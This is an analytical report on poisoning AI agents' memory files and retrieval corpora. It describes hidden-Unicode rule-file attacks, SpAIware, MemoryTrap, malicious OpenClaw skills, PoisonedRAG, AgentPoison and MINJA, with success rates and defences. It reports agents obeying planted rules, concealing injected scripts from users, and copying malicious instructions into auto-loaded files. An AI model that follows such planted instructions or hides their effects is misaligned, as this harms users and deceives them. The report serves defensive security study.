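Plain text files on the user's own computer should be the easiest form of persistent memory to inspect, and therefore the form people are most likely to inspect. Users can open them in any text editor, without a settings page or access to an operator's servers. Programmers also tend to keep their projects under version control, using software such as Git, which records every change to a file with its author and date. On GitHub, a website that hosts such projects, a contributor usually proposes a change in a pull request, a page that shows the added and deleted lines so that a colleague can read them before accepting the change.

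Inspection can still fail in at least three ways: nobody opens the file, someone opens it and sees nothing wrong, or someone approves a change without reading it. Researchers have published an example of each.

### How the files reach the model

Coding agents load some files automatically and open others only when a task seems to call for them. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. Either file can point the agent to further notes, such as a list of preferred software, which enter the prompt only if the agent decides to read them. A rule planted in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md therefore reaches every session, while a rule in the further notes affects only the sessions in which the agent reads them.

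Agents write some of these files themselves. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, describes a tool in Google's Gemini CLI that adds lines to the file GEMINI.md under the heading "Gemini Added Memories". Cline, another coding agent, can create its own rule files. It also reads rule files meant for other agents, so one planted file may affect several products.

OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, spreads its memory over more files than the coding agents do:

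| File | Agent | Contents | When it enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | Rules for a project | Start of each session |
| AGENTS.md | Codex, OpenClaw | Rules for how the agent works | Start of each session or run |
| MEMORY.md | Claude Code, OpenClaw | Notes from earlier work | In Claude Code, the first 200 lines loaded automatically when Cisco tested it |
| SOUL.md | OpenClaw | Personality and identity | Each run |
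| HEARTBEAT.md | OpenClaw | Scheduled tasks | At set intervals |

Version control covers only some of these files. A CLAUDE.md file in a project's folder is shared with the project, and colleagues can review changes to it. Claude Code's MEMORY.md files are in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, where colleagues wouldn't see a change. OpenClaw users mostly talk to their agent through a chat window that doesn't display its files, and the agent can work on a schedule while they are away. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reasonably assume that users of such agents do not routinely inspect what is stored, but they didn't measure this.

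### Rules that a reviewer cannot see

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) described an attack on rule files, the instruction files that developers share so that their coding assistants follow the same conventions. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor and on GitHub's assistant Copilot.

The attack relies on invisible characters. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbers, includes some characters with no visible shape. Many have legitimate uses, such as joining emoji or setting the direction of Hebrew and Arabic text. They don't appear on screen, but a language model receives them with the rest of the file.

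Pillar's rule file looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but contained hidden text. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple page, it produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script, and Cursor's reply to the developer did not mention it.

Everyone on a team could open such a file, but Pillar found that the hidden text was also invisible on the page where GitHub users review and approve pull requests. A careful team could therefore read every line, ask a colleague to check it, and still accept the planted rule.

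The team would have had a better chance of noticing the attack later, because the script was visible in the finished web page. Karliner writes that the malicious code bypasses typical code reviews. The demonstration supports this for the rule file, but a developer who read the new page could have asked why it loaded anything from an unfamiliar site.

Pillar planted the file itself and reports no real victims. It notified Cursor on 26 February 2025 and GitHub on 12 March. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub said that users must review the suggestions they accept from Copilot. That is fair for code that people can see, but harder to defend for rule files, because GitHub's review page didn't display the text that users were supposed to check.

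On 1 May, 50 days after Pillar's report, GitHub (2025) announced a warning on its website for any file that contains hidden Unicode text. The reader then has to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and decide whether they belong there. In a project with text in several languages, the warning could appear often, nearly always for harmless characters, and readers might learn to ignore it. It also can't help someone who copies a rule file from a forum and never views it on GitHub.

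Attackers have since used hidden characters outside the laboratory. In February 2026, the security company Snyk (2026) listed malicious OpenClaw add-ons that anyone could still download, including one that contained hidden Unicode text.

### A memory that nobody had to open

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent, Cascade, that saves memories about the user's work. In 2025 Rehberger tried SpAIware, the attack he had used on ChatGPT's Mac app, against Cascade and described the result in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. He put instructions in a source code comment and had Cascade analyse the file. Cascade saved a memory without asking him, and the planted memory then leaked later conversations through images, as it had in ChatGPT.

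Anyone who opened the source file could read the comment, and a reviewer might have questioned it in a pull request. But Rehberger found the memory in Windsurf's settings, a couple of clicks away, rather than among the project's files, so a colleague reviewing code changes would presumably never have seen it.

Windsurf displayed something in the bottom right of the window when it saved the entry. Rehberger thought that a user might overlook this and might not know where to find the memory afterwards. During his own regular use, Windsurf had a few times added a memory that he "didn't catch right away". Those entries were presumably harmless, and a rate can't be estimated from his recollection. But most users would probably miss more than he did, because he had by then spent more than a year studying attacks on AI memory and knew where the list was.

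Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 May 2025. Windsurf acknowledged it within days but then stopped answering, so he published about three months later, leaving out the working details. Windsurf promised fixes only after he published, and gave no date for them. He reports no attack on real users. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* lists the memory tool as one that runs without approval for each action, but the assessment is undated.

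### An approval that didn't mention memory

Cisco's security researchers got into Claude Code's memory by a different route that required the user's consent. They set up a project that depended on a malicious software package. When the user asked Claude Code to prepare the project, it offered to install the packages the project needed, and she agreed. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, which ordinary software often needs, and this script overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on her machine.

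The script also changed Claude Code's settings so that the attacker's text entered the prompt before each of her messages. If she had turned automatic memory off, another change would have turned it back on. The effects lasted across projects, sessions and restarts.

Cisco researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed the instruction every time. They then planted a more damaging entry in its memory and asked where to store an API key, a password that programs use to reach an online service. Claude Code recommended a source file that the whole team would receive and gave no warning, although the key should be kept out of the project's shared code.

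The victim approved the installation, but nothing in the request showed that it would change her agent's notes. To find that out, she would have had to read the package's own scripts, and a project can depend on hundreds of packages. A pull request wouldn't have shown the change either, because the notes were outside the project. She could have opened MEMORY.md at any time, and she might have noticed that her old notes were gone, since the script had replaced them.

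Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the person using the machine, and any script running under their account, as fully trusted. On this view, users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. There is a good argument for it, because a script with that much access could also steal the user's files directly, and guarding the memory alone wouldn't prevent that. But planted memory can make an attack outlast the package that delivered it. Even if the user removed the package the same afternoon, the planted notes would presumably go on shaping their code.

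Anthropic nevertheless changed Claude Code. From version 2.1.50, it no longer places user memories in the system prompt, the instructions that carry the most authority with the model. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. The change doesn't stop a script from rewriting the files, and Cisco doesn't report what happens to files that a script has already altered.

This was also a demonstration, so there is no date when a victim discovered it. The fix was in place by 14 April 2026, when Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, described the method, now named MemoryTrap, as disclosed and fixed.

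### What OpenClaw's add-ons did to its files

OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills, are folders of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities. Users get them from a public marketplace, ClawHub, where in early 2026 anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that at least 14 malicious skills appeared there between 27 and 29 January.

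The security company Koi audited all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026). It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Most included instructions to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

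Some later accounts say these attackers also targeted the agent's memory. A separate article by Snyk claims that ClawHavoc targeted SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, but Koi's own report describes no change to either file. Gadgil and colleagues credit Snyk's February study with documenting add-ons that poisoned those files. In that study, Snyk scanned 3,984 add-ons and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, but it wrote only that malicious add-ons can poison memory, and advised users to check the files. A warning about a possible attack seems to have become a report of an actual one as people repeated it.

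VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (5 February 2026) gives a first-hand account of one case, an add-on called devinism, from analysts at the malware-scanning service. The add-on presents itself as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Its instructions tell the user to run a command that downloads and immediately runs an installer. The installer adds "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads every time it runs. These lines may remain even if the user deletes the add-on.

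An OpenClaw user could open both files and would probably notice lines about an AI religion that she hadn't written. She could also have known beforehand, since the add-on's aim of persisting across sessions was stated openly. But the command runs the installer before she has seen its contents, so she approves a change to her agent's identity without reading it. VirusTotal found the add-on by examining what was on the marketplace. Its report gives no upload date or number of installations, so readers can't tell whether the lines reached any real user's files or how long they stayed.

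VirusTotal also examined an add-on named wake-up, which installs a HEARTBEAT.md file and has the agent process it every four hours. Each time, the agent contacts the publisher's server for new instructions. The analysts thought the add-on was probably an art project or a social experiment. However, *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw add-ons, lists one with a nearly identical name from the same publisher among 49 that are likely malicious, and describes it as poisoning the agent's memory.

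ClawHub responded by scanning add-ons automatically. It approves those that seem harmless, labels suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rechecks everything daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. This takes users almost no effort, but between February and May 2026, researchers at Unit 42 found five malicious add-ons that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted them after the researchers reported them.

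One of the five, money-radar, offered financial advice and had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering. The agent then had to recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. As with ZombieAgent's email, someone who read the add-on's file would have seen where the list came from but not what it contained that day, and the publisher could change the list after installation.

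Scanning the marketplace also can't clean up a user's machine. If devinism had added lines to a user's SOUL.md in January, removing it from ClawHub in February would have left those lines in place. Koi, Snyk, VirusTotal and Unit 42 made their discoveries by examining published packages, and none reports a user who found a planted line by reading her own files.

### When the agent reads the file for her

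An agent reads its instruction files far more often than any person does, so it might catch a planted entry itself. Gadgil and colleagues tested this by planting rules in the files of an invented software engineer. In each trial, they gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded whether it carried out the planted rule. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and rule, and they define attack success rate as the share of trials in which the agent carried out the rule.

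One rule required the agent to recommend a particular credit card in any conversation about money. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed it, while GPT-5.5 obeyed it every time. Another rule, which looked like a routine project requirement, was to install an outdated package with known security flaws. Opus complied in nine trials out of ten.

Detecting the credit card rule didn't get rid of it. In a longer test that asked for a summary of the user's finances between two questions about spending, the rule was still in the file at the end of nine of Opus's ten runs. Opus warned about the rule and offered to delete it. Leaving the decision to the user is defensible, because an agent that deletes whatever it finds suspicious will sometimes delete a rule the user wanted. The tests used fixed prompts, so apparently no one could accept the offer, and a real user might well have said yes. But if she missed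 the warning, the rule would still be in the file for the next session, perhaps with a weaker model.

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the rule in four of its ten runs. In some trials, Haiku and GPT-5.2 also replaced the rule with a policy of their own. This protected the user but left her with another rule she hadn't written. In the test with the outdated package, GPT-5.2 made things worse by copying the planted instruction into AGENTS.md, which loads automatically.

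A third rule called for code that prints the user's private login key. Haiku added this code to a new file in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. The researchers attribute the increase to Haiku finding its earlier file, with the code already in it, in the second session. A user who then deleted the rule from CLAUDE.md would still have had copies of the malicious code in her project, though they would show up in version control as new lines in files that colleagues review.

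These tests began with the rule already in place. Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get agents to add such a rule after reading outside content, and found this difficult. The difficulty may have been due more to their attempts than to the agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model specifically to write malicious emails, and with GPT-5.4 running OpenClaw they succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases. They counted a case as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and later acted on it.

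### Approving writes and locking files

Rehberger recommends that Windsurf ask the user before saving a memory, as he had proposed for ChatGPT. He says the coding agents Devin and Manus already do this. Under this rule, an agent working overnight would have to wait for the user to return before saving its notes. In Cisco's example, the victim agreed to an installation and a script wrote to the files directly, so an approval rule inside the memory tool wouldn't have applied.

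VirusTotal recommends treating instruction files like server access keys, making them immutable by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing them like code. Locking the files prevents the agent from planting anything in them, but also from saving what it learns from its work. The user would have to unlock the file and type in anything she wanted the agent to remember. If she can remove the lock from her own account, a script running under that account may be able to remove it too.

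A developer could lock the rules and let the agent write its notes in a separate file under version control. If the notes run to 180 lines and the agent added six this week, Git can show her just those six, which take a minute to check. It can also show her deleted lines, an advantage over lists of saved memories, which usually don't. But she still has to check the changes, and a note planted between checks can affect the agent's behavior until she finds it.

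Some users don't want even that much work. ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* describes an add-on that openly lets the agent revise its own memory and configuration, and that commits the changes to Git automatically. After a month, the project's history could contain a dated record of every change even if nobody had read any of them. The listing for a related add-on, *Openclaw Soul Publish*, warns that the agent may change parts of its own identity without explicit approval, and advises users to choose a supervised setting and audit the change logs periodically. People who install a self-revising agent to avoid managing its notes have an obvious reason to skip both.

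## Poisoned document collections that AI systems search

A developer can read an agent's notes file in a few minutes, but a retrieval corpus can hold millions of passages from many contributors, and nobody would normally read all of it. Its contents are also harder to verify. A user who sees a saved memory that she is a vegetarian knows whether it is true, but nobody who maintains an archive of support tickets knows whether every ticket in it is true. A passage planted in a shared collection can also reach everyone who asks the relevant question, while a planted saved memory affects one account.

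### Two conditions for a planted passage

The system converts the user's question and each passage in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds to the prompt the few passages, often five, whose numbers are closest to the question's.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions from this process. The system has to retrieve the planted passage for the attacker's chosen question, and the passage has to lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt. In their running example, the attacker wants the model to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI.

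Their comparisons show that an attack works best when each planted passage combines a copy of the question with a false statement. When they planted only copies of the question, the system retrieved them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% of the questions because the copies contained no answer. When they planted only false statements, the system retrieved about half of them and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions. Passages that combined the two succeeded for 97%.

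### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add passages to the collection but could not read it or send test questions to the system. If the collection was built from Wikipedia, the attacker could add passages by editing articles, and the researchers cite an estimate that malicious edits could reach at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For each dataset, they planted five passages for each of 100 questions. They defined attack success rate as the share of those questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

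| Collection | Passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (from Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (from Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (from the web) | 8,841,823 | 91% |
| Full copy of English Wikipedia | 21,015,324 | 94–100%, depending on the questions |

Five planted passages make up about two in every million passages in the smallest of these collections. The collections' size did not protect them, because the planted passages only had to compete with the few genuine ones on the same subject.

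The researchers also asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. The system retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and the passages changed none of the answers. An operator who tested the system on random questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

The paper tests four defences. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate only to between 79% and 93%. A filter for badly written text could not catch most of the planted passages without also rejecting a large share of genuine ones. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because the planted passages all differed. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped most, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

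### AgentPoison

Agents also search collections of examples to decide how to act. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three such agents: a driving agent with about 23,000 driving experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a health records agent with 700 examples of earlier tasks. Each planted entry contained a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that the agent would retrieve the entry whenever a request included it. The driving agent, for example, would then stop suddenly.

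The researchers planted 20 entries in the driving agent's store (0.09% of the store), four in the question-answering agent's (0.04%) and two in the health agent's (0.29%). The health agent's share is above the "less than 0.1%" in the paper's abstract.

In 81.2% of tests with the trigger, every example the agent retrieved was planted. The intended harm followed in 62.6% of tests, though that figure probably includes some failures the attack didn't cause. In tests of a rival method on the question-answering agent, the retrieved examples were all planted only 1.2% of the time, yet the method scored 45.1% for harm. That agent got about half of its answers wrong without any attack, and a wrong answer appears to count as harm whatever caused it.

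When the trigger was absent, the poisoned agents' accuracy fell by an average of 0.74%, so a user could work with one for months and see nothing unusual.

However, the attack works only if a request contains the trigger and the attacker can write directly to the store. Dash and colleagues, in their study of memory poisoning, consider the need for direct write access a limit on how far the attack applies to real deployments. Attackers can more easily write to a store built from public web pages than to a private log, although they may also be able to get an agent to save a false record of its own past tasks.

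### Lower success in more realistic systems

Later researchers repeated these attacks under conditions closer to those of working products, and most of the success rates fell. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on the same datasets. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 97% originally, perhaps because the two teams used different models and judged answers differently. When Zhang's team added more correct passages about each target question to the collection, success dropped to 11%.

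An attacker will therefore find it harder to change the answer to a question that hundreds of documents answer correctly. This protection is weakest for obscure subjects, where a few planted passages may be the only ones on the subject. It also varies with the attack. *CorruptRAG*, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one passage per question. In the benchmark, its stronger version succeeded for 88% of the Natural Questions targets, and for 50% after the correct passages were added to the collection.

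Working systems also cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, and many use a second model, called a reranker, to sort the retrieved chunks by how well they answer the question. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks are effective only when documents need no such preparation, as when they are very short. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a poisoned document's match to the target question remained in its best chunk. With the smallest chunks they tested, PoisonedRAG's documents kept a median of 32% of the match, and rerankers reliably promoted only chunks that kept about 70%. The researchers then designed an attack that accounted for chunking, and it kept 81%.

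The original passages in PoisonedRAG were each the question plus about 30 words, so they would presumably survive chunking if an attacker could add them as separate documents. The loss from chunking matters more when the attacker has to hide text inside a longer document.

The search method also affects how often planted documents are retrieved. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. With a search based on meaning alone, the system retrieved the planted documents in 38% of attacks. Adding a keyword search cut this to zero. When attackers prepared for both kinds of search, the rate was 20–44%, at worst higher than the original 38%. The paper still recommends the combined search as an easy first defence, which seems reasonable against attackers who don't know about it.

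Combining several defences works better than using any one alone, but in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a combination that reduced attack success to 25.6% also made the system six times slower. Defences can also cause errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers from clean and poisoned collections, each with and without a defence. They found that existing defences sometimes produced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before, which attack success rate alone does not show.

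So the early figures of over 90% are too high for many real systems, but an attacker who adapts can regain much of the difference. Extra correct passages, a reranker or a keyword search may keep a planted passage out of current answers, but none of them removes it from the collection, so it could still take effect after the operator changes the search settings.

### How much a reviewer would have to read

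Someone has to find a planted passage before it can be removed. Suppose a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of a collection that holds *k* planted passages. She skips each planted passage with probability 1 − *f* and all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so she reads at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With five planted passages, she needs to read 12.9% of the collection, or about 347,000 passages in Natural Questions, for an even chance of finding at least one. If she reads 1%, or nearly 27,000 passages, her chance is 4.9%.

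The table gives the reading needed for an even chance in several of the stores that researchers attacked, assuming 30 seconds per entry:

| Store | Planted entries | Share to read | Entries to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 12.9% | 347,000 | 2,900 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 50% | 1.34 million | 11,200 |
| Full copy of Wikipedia | 5 | 12.9% | 2.72 million | 22,700 |
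| Driving agent | 20 | 3.4% | 780 | 6.5 |
| Question-answering agent | 4 | 15.9% | 1,590 | 13 |
| Health-records agent | 2 | 29.3% | 205 | 1.7 |

The first row comes to about 72 working weeks of reading for a 50% chance of detecting the poisoning. The agents' stores would take far less time, and one person could read the whole health-records store in a day.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a planted passage when she reads it. In *SilentRetrieval*, human annotators flagged 14.7% of the planted passages and 7.3% of the ordinary ones, a difference that might be due to chance. If the reviewer did as well as those annotators, she would have to read 88% of the Natural Questions collection for an even chance of flagging at least one of five planted passages. She would also flag about 172,000 ordinary ones.

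An attacker who targets more questions is easier to catch. Targeting ten questions with five passages each puts 50 planted passages in the Natural Questions collection. A reviewer would then have to read about 37,000 passages, or 1.4% of the collection, for an even chance of finding one, which would still take around 300 hours.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find poisoned documents. If an operator trusts what is already in the collection, reviewers can instead read only the new documents. A company that adds 200 documents a week to its handbook could have somebody read all of them, much as a developer reads the latest changes to an agent's notes. This works as long as the additions stay few and the reader knows the subject, but not for a system that takes in thousands of web pages a day.

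### Starting from a suspicious answer

A user who doubts a particular answer has far less to read, because the search has already narrowed millions of passages to the five the system used, including any planted one. If the system kept or displayed those five, she can check them all in two and a half minutes at the same reading speed. Lewis and colleagues' early claim that people could inspect "accessed knowledge" fits this case well.

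But someone has to doubt the answer first. A user who already knows that Tim Cook doesn't run OpenAI will spot that error at once, but people usually ask questions because they don't know the answers, and to them a wrong date or supplier looks no different from a right one.

Opening the sources might even reassure her. In the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so on most questions all five passages would have supported the false answer. To find the problem, she would have to look outside the collection or ask where the passages came from.

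Zou and colleagues judged manual checks of this kind time-consuming and less practical, because wrong answers have many other causes. Their own system, without any attack, correctly answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets. If users ask it 10,000 questions, an attacker has targeted ten of them, and the attack works almost every time, about ten poisoned answers will be mixed in with up to 3,000 innocent failures, some of which are just "I don't know". An operator who traced every failure would work through roughly 300 ordinary ones for each attack. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer failures to trace but may also make users less inclined to check.

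The operator could reduce this work by tracing only the answers that would do the most harm if wrong, such as drug doses or payment details. Automatically comparing answers with a second, independent collection could flag suspect ones before a user questions them, but it would require another search per question.

### How long hoaxes last on Wikipedia

The attacks on these collections were demonstrations, so they don't show how long poisoned documents would go undetected in practice, but measurements from Wikipedia offer a comparison. Anyone can contribute to Wikipedia, millions of people read it, and several of the test collections come from it.

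Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoaxes on the English Wikipedia, each a whole article about a person, event or thing that doesn't exist. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol, reaching 80% within an hour and 95% within a day. The researchers measured how long each hoax lasted after patrol before an editor flagged it.

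| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Patrol caught nearly all the hoaxes that were detected early. Over the day following the first hour, when anyone in the world could see them, only another 2% of all hoaxes were caught. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

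Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted longer got more views in total, and 24 of them had over 10,000 each. Editors reviewed and approved an article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, and it held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years before someone exposed it in 2012.

This is the best evidence so far that inspection can work in practice on a large shared collection. Inspection worked because volunteers had a list of new articles and a standing duty to read them. A company's document archive or a store of scraped web pages may have no such routine. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) notes that even Wikipedia typically has a backlog of manual checks of article quality.

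The figures probably make planted passages look easier to catch than they are. They cover only hoaxes that someone eventually caught, and they leave out false facts inserted into genuine articles, which Wikipedia has no way of tagging one by one. A poisoner would have good reason to prefer such insertions. Patrol covers new articles, so other readers would have to catch a false edit to an old one.

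Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people could tell a hoax from a real article without looking anything up. Shown one of each, they picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program reached 86% on the same pairs. It gained most from facts outside the text, such as the creator's editing history and how other articles linked to the page. In their summary, Kumar and colleagues write that an article's relation to other articles is much harder to fake than its content.

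Those clues may disappear when an operator turns Wikipedia into a retrieval corpus. For their chatbot, Zou and colleagues kept only the text and split each article into 100-word pieces. A reviewer who opened that collection would presumably not see who wrote a passage or which articles linked to it.

Copying also changes how long a hoax lasts. The chatbot used a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. If an editor had deleted a hoax the next morning, the hoax would have stayed in the copy until the operator replaced that copy. A copy made at a random moment will mostly contain the hoaxes that survive longest. For every 90 hoaxes that editors flag within an hour, about one lasts a year or more. After patrol, those 90 are online for a total of at most 90 hours, while the long-lived one is online for at least 8,760, so it is nearly a hundred times as likely to be in the copy as the other 90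 combined.

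## Can a reader or a filter recognise a planted entry?

Someone who reads through a memory store can remove a planted entry only if it looks wrong to them, and attackers can write entries that look ordinary. Suppose a sauce company plants the line "User prefers recipes with short ingredient lists" in the vegetarian user's saved memories. She sees the line when she checks the list, but she does like simple cooking, so she leaves it there. The company's recipes count its ready-made curry sauce as one ingredient. When she asks for a curry, the assistant compares several recipes and recommends the company's because it has the shortest ingredient list.

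This example is invented. The line contains no brand name or instruction and may even be true. It does harm only when one of the company's recipes is among the choices. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *A-MemGuard*, a rule to put urgent-looking emails first. The rule seems sensible until a phishing email arrives, so they argue that checking entries one at a time is unreliable. Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal attacks, whose text contains telltale wording such as "remember" or "from now on", from weak-signal attacks, whose text reads like legitimate content.

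### Records planted by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, attacked agents that learn from their own past work. Such an agent saves a question with the reasoning it produced, then retrieves the most similar records as examples when a new question comes in. For their attack, MINJA, they assume that many users share one store. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the answers.

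In one test, the agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the attacker wanted it to look up patient B whenever someone asked about patient A:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent repeats the explanation as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B and saves the record.
3. The attacker asks again with less and less of the explanation. The agent now has its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps making the switch.
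4. In the end, the agent saves a record that consists of an ordinary question about A and reasoning that leads to B.
5. A doctor asks about patient A, and the agent retrieves the planted records and follows them.

In Dong and colleagues' tests, the agent generated the attacker's reasoning for an average of 98.2% of attack queries (the injection success rate). That reasoning then appeared in the responses to an average of 76.8% of later questions about the victim (the attack success rate). The attack success rate ranged from 57% for the patient test to 98.9% for a shopping agent, and exceeded 70% in three of the six combinations of agent, model and data.

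A reviewer who opened one of the final records would see the claim that patient A's data is under patient B, in the agent's own words. Hospitals do merge duplicate patient records, so she would have to check the patient database to find out that the claim was false. Some other planted records would have been easier to spot. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the false reasoning moved the answer four letters along the alphabet, which a person would probably find strange.

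### What six genuine records changed

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned how well MINJA would work against an agent that had been in use for some time. When the agent's memory was empty, their version of the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When they started the agent with six genuine records, two of them about the victim, the success rate fell to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

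With Llama, nearly all the planted records still got into the store. They had no effect because the genuine records led the agent to the right patient, so nobody would have had a wrong answer to investigate. When the agent could retrieve ten records instead of three, attack success rose to 27% with Llama and 38% with GPT-4o-mini. An operator who raised that limit might therefore activate planted records that had been harmless for months.

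The attack in the retest was also weaker. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and two to four attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 queries for each pair and repeated them with shorter and shorter explanations. When Dong and colleagues increased other users' genuine queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 69% to 31% in the patient test but stayed above 80% for the shopping agent and in a test that swapped medications.

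So genuine records on the same subject protect an agent, much as extra correct passages protected document collections. Sunil and colleagues go further and conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but six records are too few to establish that. Most of those millions would concern other patients, and a patient admitted yesterday might have none.

### False memories from documents and emails

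MINJA needs a memory store shared between users, but most personal assistants keep a separate one for each user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They used one language model to write hidden instructions and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents and false memories. They then tried the template on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's manner, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent uses its tools.

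The table gives results for assistants that write their own memories. An attempt counted as stored if another model judged that the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning. The last column gives the share of related tasks in which the agent acted on the memory once it was in the prompt.

| Model | Stored: preferences and manner | Stored: agent actions | Acted on in related agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
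| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

As a baseline, the researchers put the false memory in a made-up user review at the end of the document. This worked less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models, but 37–79% of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek. The main attack also worked less often when a separate program wrote the memories instead of the assistant, succeeding 14–86% of the time for preferences and manner.

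Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest false memories, and when it didn't store one, it was more likely than the other models to refuse openly rather than ignore the attempt without comment. An open refusal warns the user that something is wrong with the document, which might lead her to check what the document had already put in the assistant's memory.

A separate model selected memories for each new chat. It picked the planted one 90–98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3–18% of the time when it wasn't. A planted memory about travel insurance would therefore leave most conversations unchanged, and the user would see its effect mainly when she asked about travel insurance and had a reason to accept the answer. The researchers found these memories most effective when they resembled useful background to the task.

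Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, moved the attack to office agents that read the user's email and calendar. In their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker just sends a message, such as an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves this as it would any other message, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the email to the attacker.

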